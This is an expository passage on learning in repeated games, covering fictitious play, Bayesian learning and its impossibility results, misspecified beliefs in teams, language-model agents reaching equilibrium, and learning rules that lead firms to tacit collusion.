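The players earn more in this cycle than in equilibrium. In every period one of them earns 1, and each player's long-run average stays between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 1/3 in equilibrium. But each could earn much more by noticing that the other changes action only after long, predictable runs. Van Strien and Sparrow study a family of games that includes Shapley's and find many periodic and chaotic paths.

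Whether play reaches the equilibrium can depend on the starting point. Shapley assumed that each player begins with a particular action. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, started the players from random mixed strategies instead and reached the equilibrium about a third of the time in a representative game of this class. Even if the shares converge to the equilibrium, the players need not benefit. In the version above, suppose A starts with beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 about B's three actions, B starts with beliefs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 about A's, and each player's initial beliefs count as one observation. Both players then switch in every period, cycling through the pairs of actions (1, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 1). All the shares converge to 1/3, but the players are stuck like Ann and Bob and never earn anything.

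### Shocks that make behaviour random

In fictitious play, players' beliefs can match a mixed equilibrium, but their behaviour never does, because a best reply is almost always a single action. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps addressed this in 1993 with stochastic fictitious play, which gives each player small random payoff shocks in every period, like those that smoothed the monopolist's choice of price. Each player sees only its own shocks, so its choice looks random to its opponent.

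Because beliefs are averages of past play, the ordinary differential equation method applies. If x lists the players' mixed strategies, late beliefs follow

x′ = B(x) − x,

where B(x) gives the probabilities with which the players choose each action when their beliefs are x and the shocks have yet to occur. A common choice is the logit rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(payoff/η). The noise level η is small when the shocks are small.

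In matching pennies with logit choice, beliefs spiral into 1/2. In the linearised equation, the distance to 1/2 shrinks at rate 1 as the beliefs rotate around it, so the typical error in each belief is eventually 0.5/√t, the same as for someone estimating the probability of heads from t tosses of a fair coin. The players' actual probabilities also converge to 1/2, so each player's assumption that the opponent draws from a fixed distribution is false during learning but becomes true in the limit.

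Fudenberg and Kreps, and later Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch (1999), proved that both beliefs and behaviour converge in games with two players and two actions each. Hofbauer and Sandholm added four classes of games with more actions:

- zero-sum games
- potential games, in which one function records every player's gain from changing its own action
- supermodular games, in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others
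- games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, a mixed strategy that does better against rivals than the rivals do against themselves.

For supermodular games, they prove that higher beliefs always lead to higher replies, so almost all solutions of the equation converge to a rest point. For the other games, they show that the random shocks have the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount from the payoff to each mix of actions. After this subtraction, they find a function that falls along every solution, which rules out cycles.

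Some cycles persist despite the shocks. Benaïm and Hirsch showed that stochastic fictitious play fails to converge in James Jordan's three-player version of matching pennies. In the version of Shapley's game above, the linearised equation has eigenvalues with real part −1 + 1/(6η), so the equilibrium is stable if η is above 1/6 and unstable if it is below. The noise at this threshold is small, since a player who is sure which action wins still chooses it 99.5% of the time.

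Multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing the noise by ten, so higher stakes should make the equilibrium less stable. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports experiments that test this prediction. Fixed pairs of people repeatedly played one of two games with three actions, at high or low stakes. Each game had a single equilibrium in mixed strategies. The theory predicted that it would be stable in one game and, at high enough stakes, unstable in the other. Average play was close to equilibrium in every treatment, but the data also contained strong cycles. As the example of Ann and Bob shows, averages close to equilibrium are weak evidence that people have learned to play it.

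### Beliefs about whole strategies

A player can avoid a false model of its opponents by forming beliefs about their strategies instead of their average behaviour. A strategy in a repeated game gives the probability of each action after every possible history, so it can include learning. An opponent who always copies your last action may change its own action often, but it follows one fixed strategy.

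Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players with suitable beliefs learn to predict one another. In the simplest version of their condition, known as a grain of truth, each player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the opponents actually use. Each player must also know its own payoffs and choose a strategy that maximises its discounted payoff given its beliefs.

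A short calculation shows why the grain of truth is so powerful. Let P be the true probability distribution over sequences of play, and let the player's distribution be

P̂ = εP + (1 − ε)R,

where ε is the weight on the truth and R is anything else. The player gives every sequence at least ε times its true probability, so the expected log-likelihood ratio of P to P̂ never exceeds log(1/ε), however many periods pass. This ratio is also the sum, over all periods, of the expected KL divergence between the true probabilities for the next period and the player's forecast. The total forecasting error over an infinite game is therefore finite.

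For example, if ε = 0.001, the total is at most 6.9. Each period in which the player's probability for some action is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02, so on average there can be at most about 345 such periods in the whole game.

This argument does not average out independent noise, so it needs neither a law of large numbers nor a stable distribution. The opponents' behaviour may depend on the player's actions in any way, because that dependence is part of the strategy to which the prior gives weight. Doob's martingale step also held regardless of dependence, but it used the learner's own probabilities, whereas here the forecasts become accurate under the true probabilities.

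Once all players forecast accurately and reply optimally, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They may still be wrong about what would follow actions that nobody takes, so Kalai and Lehrer construct an equilibrium that produces almost the same play by changing the players' strategies only at histories that do not occur.

### The conflict between predicting and optimising

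The objection to this result concerns where the grain of truth comes from. No prior can cover every strategy. For any method of forecasting, some strategy always does what the method considers less likely, and the method will be wrong about it by at least 1/2 in every period in which the opponent has two actions to choose from. A player must therefore take some strategies more seriously than others. Nachbar calls these the conventional strategies and asks for three things:

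1. Neutrality: the conventional set does not build in an equilibrium from the start. The same criteria apply to both players, whatever the payoffs. If a strategy is conventional, so is the same strategy with its actions relabelled. For every conventional strategy that randomises, some non-random strategy that uses only the same actions is conventional too.
2. Prediction: if both players use conventional strategies, each learns to predict the other.
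3. Optimisation: each player has a conventional strategy that is a best reply to its beliefs.

Sets of strategies with limited complexity, such as all strategies that depend on at most the last ten periods, are neutral. If all three conditions held, players with such beliefs would choose conventional strategies, learn to predict one another and approach a Nash equilibrium.

Nachbar proved that no beliefs satisfy all three conditions for both players in repeated matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors or battle of the sexes (a game in which two people want to meet but prefer different places). The same holds in any repeated game where neither player has a weakly dominant action, if the players are impatient enough.

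Matching pennies shows how the proof works. Suppose some non-random conventional strategy s is optimal for A. By neutrality, B has a conventional strategy that shows the opposite of s after every history. If B used it, A would lose every period by following s. By the prediction condition, A would also learn to foresee B's choices, and would then want to match them instead of following s. So s cannot be optimal. Randomising does not help A, because if a random strategy is a best reply, so is every non-random strategy that uses only actions the random one might choose, including the conventional one that neutrality guarantees.

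A can treat s as optimal only if A is certain that B will not use the strategy that defeats s. According to the abstract of the version Nachbar published in 1997, under neutral beliefs each player chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play.

For example, suppose each player thinks the other either tosses a fair coin every period, always shows heads or always shows tails, and gives all three positive probability. A player whose opponent did use one of these strategies would soon identify it. But none of the three is a best reply, because a best reply must use what the player learns. One best reply for A is to show heads or tails in the first period and then always show what B showed first. One for B is to show either side in the first period and then always show the opposite of what A showed first.

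Suppose both show heads in the first period. From then on, A always shows heads and B always shows tails. After the second period, A has seen one head and one tail, so it is certain that B is tossing a coin. It expects to break even whatever it does and keeps showing heads, and B wins every time. A remains sure that the tails come from a fair coin, and no further evidence can change its mind, because it has ruled out every other strategy it considered.

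Fictitious play fails for the same reason. The memoryless strategies are a neutral set, and players who consider only these would learn to predict any of them. But the players' best replies depend on the past and therefore fall outside the set. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) extended the impossibility result by replacing neutrality with a more general condition.

### Uncertainty about the opponent's payoffs

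Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, removed all restrictions on beliefs and learning rules. In their example, two people play matching pennies every day for prizes such as an ice-cream cone, a milk shake or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize, and their tastes never change.

For players who care only about the current period, the argument has three steps.

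Suppose both players forecast well. If both had definite intentions, each would foresee the other's choice, and the one who was about to lose would switch. So at least one of them must intend to randomise.

A rational player randomises only when the two actions are equally good. If B expects heads with probability 0.127, for example, B randomises only if a particular weighted sum of B's values for the four prizes is exactly zero.

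B's forecast depends only on its initial beliefs and the play so far, so there are only finitely many forecasts it could make on any given day. If B's tastes come from a continuous distribution, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero. So, with probability one, every day at least one learner's forecast is substantially wrong.

The proof is much harder for patient players, because they can use conditional plans that don't involve randomising and because indifference between two plans no longer gives a linear equation. Foster and Young prove that in zero-sum games whose equilibria all use every action, with small random changes to the payoffs, at least one player almost surely never learns to predict. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. According to the published abstract, predictions differ substantially from the true probabilities in a positive fraction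 of periods. An outside observer might still see average frequencies that look like an equilibrium, as in ordinary fictitious play.

The result depends heavily on exact optimisation and on payoffs that are drawn only once. In stochastic fictitious play, new shocks arrive every period, so a player whose beliefs make heads and tails almost equally good chooses each about half the time, and the opponent can learn these probabilities. Foster and Young's players would choose the slightly better action every time. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the application, but small daily changes in mood or circumstances seem more plausible than tastes that stay exactly fixed.

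### Predicting only what rational players do

*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) challenges Nachbar's prediction condition, which requires a player to be able to learn every conventional strategy of the opponent, including strategies that no sensible opponent would use. Norman requires only that players can learn to predict optimal play.

In a game where two players earn something only if they choose different actions, player 1 might always choose heads. In Nachbar's argument, the opponent that defeats this strategy also always chooses heads, and both earn nothing. But this opponent, which Norman calls an "evil twin", hurts itself as much as it hurts player 1. A rational opponent who had learned to predict player 1 would choose tails. Player 1 can therefore ignore the evil twin without making a mistake, and optimal play and accurate prediction are compatible.

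In matching pennies, the evil twin is rational, because A's loss is B's gain. Norman's condition for the conflict to persist compares two payoffs for each player. The first is what the player gets by committing to its best single action when the opponent replies in its own interest. The second is the lowest payoff the opponent can force on the player when the player replies optimally. Norman calls a game MM* if the first payoff is lower than the second for both players. Matching pennies is an MM* game, where the two payoffs are −1 and 0, and so is Shapley's game, where they are 0 and 1/3. In the game where the players want to choose different actions, the first payoff is at least as high as the second, so the conflict disappears. Norman's impossibility result for MM* games applies when players discount the future heavily.

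Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks whether AI agents based on language models would reach a Nash equilibrium if they met repeatedly, without any special training for it. Kang assumes that such an agent draws one hypothesis about the opponents' strategies at random from its posterior and replies to that, instead of calculating the best reply to its whole belief. As the posterior concentrates, the drawn hypothesis usually predicts play well, so the agent's replies become nearly optimal along the path of play. Kang then adapts Kalai and Lehrer's argument to show that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, even when the agents start out not knowing their own payoffs and see only noisy ones.

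The theorem does not overcome the objections, because it assumes a grain of truth and excludes MM* games, such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. Kang justifies the exclusion by arguing that realised play in these games need not be close to any equilibrium. The grain of truth is the stronger assumption, since independently developed agents may well use strategies that their opponents consider impossible.

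Kang also tested the theory with the open model Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, from the prisoner's dilemma to a game about marketing promotions. One version of the agent only predicted the opponent's next move and replied to it. The theory predicts that such agents can reach an equilibrium of the single-period game but generally cannot sustain equilibria in which players cooperate for the sake of later rewards. Another version, which drew hypotheses about the opponent's whole strategy and planned ahead, should be able to do both. The simulations confirmed these predictions, but each agent played against a copy of itself, the case in which the grain-of-truth condition is most likely to hold.

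### Teams with false models

Many players have a false model of both the environment and one another, but a false model of others can be harmless. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games*, study agents in a network whose costs depend on their neighbours' actions. Each agent sees only a noisy total of these effects. If each agent treats this total as a constant and learns its value, the Berk–Nash equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium of the true game, because the total is constant at a steady state. If each agent instead thinks the total depends only on the average action of a few neighbours, when others also matter, the two equilibria differ. Learning still converges to a unique Berk–Nash equilibrium if agents respond weakly enough to one another and the data keep varying.

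Cuimin Ba and Alice Gindin (2023) studied teams whose overconfident members learn about their environment while knowing about one another's overconfidence. Suppose the worker who overrated their ability while inferring the return to effort now shares a project with a second worker. The project's output is (1 + x_1 + x_2) × θ* plus noise, where x_1 and x_2 are the workers' efforts and the true return θ* is 1. An overconfident worker is certain that the 1 in the bracket is a 2. As before, each worker's best effort equals the return they believe in.

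If only worker 1 is overconfident, worker 2 exerts the right effort of 1, and worker 1 ends up believing that the return is 0.73. If both are overconfident, both end up believing it is 0.71. When worker 2 exerts less effort, effort accounts for less of the output, so the false belief about ability distorts worker 1's inference more. Worker 1's lower effort has the same effect on worker 2. Ba and Gindin call this learning mutually reinforcing. They also describe settings in which one member's response to a false belief makes the other's belief less distorted.

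### Small mistakes about other people's beliefs

Murooka and Yamamoto drop the assumption that players know about each other's biases. In their model, each player overestimates how much others share its view, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. If player i thinks the team's ability is A_i and player j thinks it is A_j, player i believes that j's view is γA_i + (1 − γ)A_j, where γ is between 0 and 1. Player i also believes that this is common knowledge.

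In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Murooka and Yamamoto show that in a class of games, an arbitrarily small bias can prevent correct learning. Players learn the truth without the bias, but with it, the probability that their beliefs converge to an approximately correct state is zero.

The following example, with γ = 1, illustrates the mechanism. The output of a project is

θ + X − θX/2 + ability + noise,

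where θ is the project's unknown quality and X is the total effort of its two members. The better the project, the less extra effort adds. Each member earns the output minus a cost of 0.4 times the square of their effort, so a member who expects quality θ exerts an effort of 1.25 − 0.625θ. Members see the output but not each other's effort. The true quality is 1.

If both members know the team's ability and start with the same prior, they always agree about the quality. Each therefore predicts the other's effort correctly, and both learn that the quality is 1.

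Suppose member 2 slightly overestimates the team's ability and each member assumes that the other agrees with them. Member 2 attributes to ability some of the output that quality produced, becomes a little more pessimistic about the project, and works a little harder, which member 1 does not expect. If their beliefs about quality differ by a small amount D, member 2's effort is 0.625D higher than member 1 expects, which raises output by 0.31D. Member 1 attributes the extra output to quality. Near the truth, a unit of quality adds 0.375 to output, so member 1 infers a quality 0.83D above its true value. By the same reasoning, member 2 sees less output than expected and infers a quality 0.83D below its true value.

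The new data therefore imply estimates that differ by 1.67D, although the members' beliefs differed by only D. The difference grows roughly like t^0.67. If member 2 overestimates the ability by only 0.001, the difference reaches 0.2 once the number of periods has grown about 360-fold. If both know that the quality is between 0.5 and 1.5, member 2 eventually becomes certain that it is 0.5 and member 1 that it is about 1.45, even though they have seen exactly the same outputs.

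There is a steady state close to the truth, in which member 2 is slightly more optimistic than member 1, but it is unstable because any small departure from it grows in the same way. An analyst who looked only for steady states would conclude that a small bias has small effects. If the members knew each other's views, each would predict the other's effort correctly, and the error of 0.001 would distort only member 2's belief, by less than 0.003.

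In 2020 Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii showed that small mistakes about how others think can ruin learning when people learn mostly by watching one another. In their model, people see informative evidence of their own only once, but regular feedback solves the problem. Murooka and Yamamoto show that players can fail to learn even when they get feedback in every period. Their examples include air pollution, lobbying and competition between two firms. They obtain similar results when players correctly understand the environment but don't realise that they started with different priors, and when only one player projects its views onto the other.

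The conclusion depends on how strongly and in which direction beliefs affect actions. If a better project made effort more productive, an optimistic member would work harder, expect the other member to do the same and be disappointed by the output. The members' beliefs would then move back together. The earlier *Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players* (Murooka and Yamamoto, 2021) gives a condition under which the beliefs and actions of players with such mistakes converge to a steady state.

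### How learning rules can lead to collusion

A repeated game often has many equilibria, so players who learn to play an equilibrium could end up in very different ones. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse a learning rule and determine which equilibria survive under it.

Time is divided into long stretches called epochs. In each epoch, every player has a belief about how the others choose, plays an almost optimal reply to it, and keeps that policy fixed. At the end of the epoch, some players run a statistical test of whether the data fit their belief. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random, while a player whose belief passes usually keeps it but sometimes explores by drawing a new one anyway. The probability of exploring is ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the discounted payoff the player expects,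 and f is an increasing function, so players who expect higher payoffs explore less.

This design avoids the moving-target problem because nobody changes policy during an epoch. Each player observes opponents whose behaviour follows fixed probabilities, so ordinary statistical tests work, even with noisy signals of the opponents' actions.

The exploration rule determines which equilibria last. Suppose ξ = 0.01 and f(V) = V. A player who expects a payoff of 1 abandons a belief that passed the test 1% of the time, while a player who expects 2 does so 0.01% of the time. An equilibrium in which both players get 2 lasts much longer than one in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 1, because the player who gets 1 abandons its belief far more often. Wang and Wu prove that as ξ and the testing errors go to zero, players spend almost all epochs near equilibria that maximize the smallest f(V)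 among the players. If the players have different functions f, a player who explores more readily at a given payoff can steer the group towards equilibria that favour that player.

They apply this to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. If the firms are patient enough, base their output on a long enough public record and can monitor one another accurately enough, then for suitable learning parameters every outcome that survives in the long run gives each firm more profit than the equilibrium of the single-period game. If the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. The firms don't need to communicate or aim for joint profit. Competitive outcomes are also equilibria, but firms that earn little in them explore more often and eventually move away from them.

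Wang and Wu describe collusion as inevitable under these conditions. Their conclusion holds in the limit of rare exploration, and the rarer exploration is, the longer the firms take to leave a competitive equilibrium. It also depends on the rule. If firms revised their policies at different times, they would again face opponents who change during the test. If their exploration did not depend on their profits, they would have no reason to abandon a competitive outcome faster than a collusive one.
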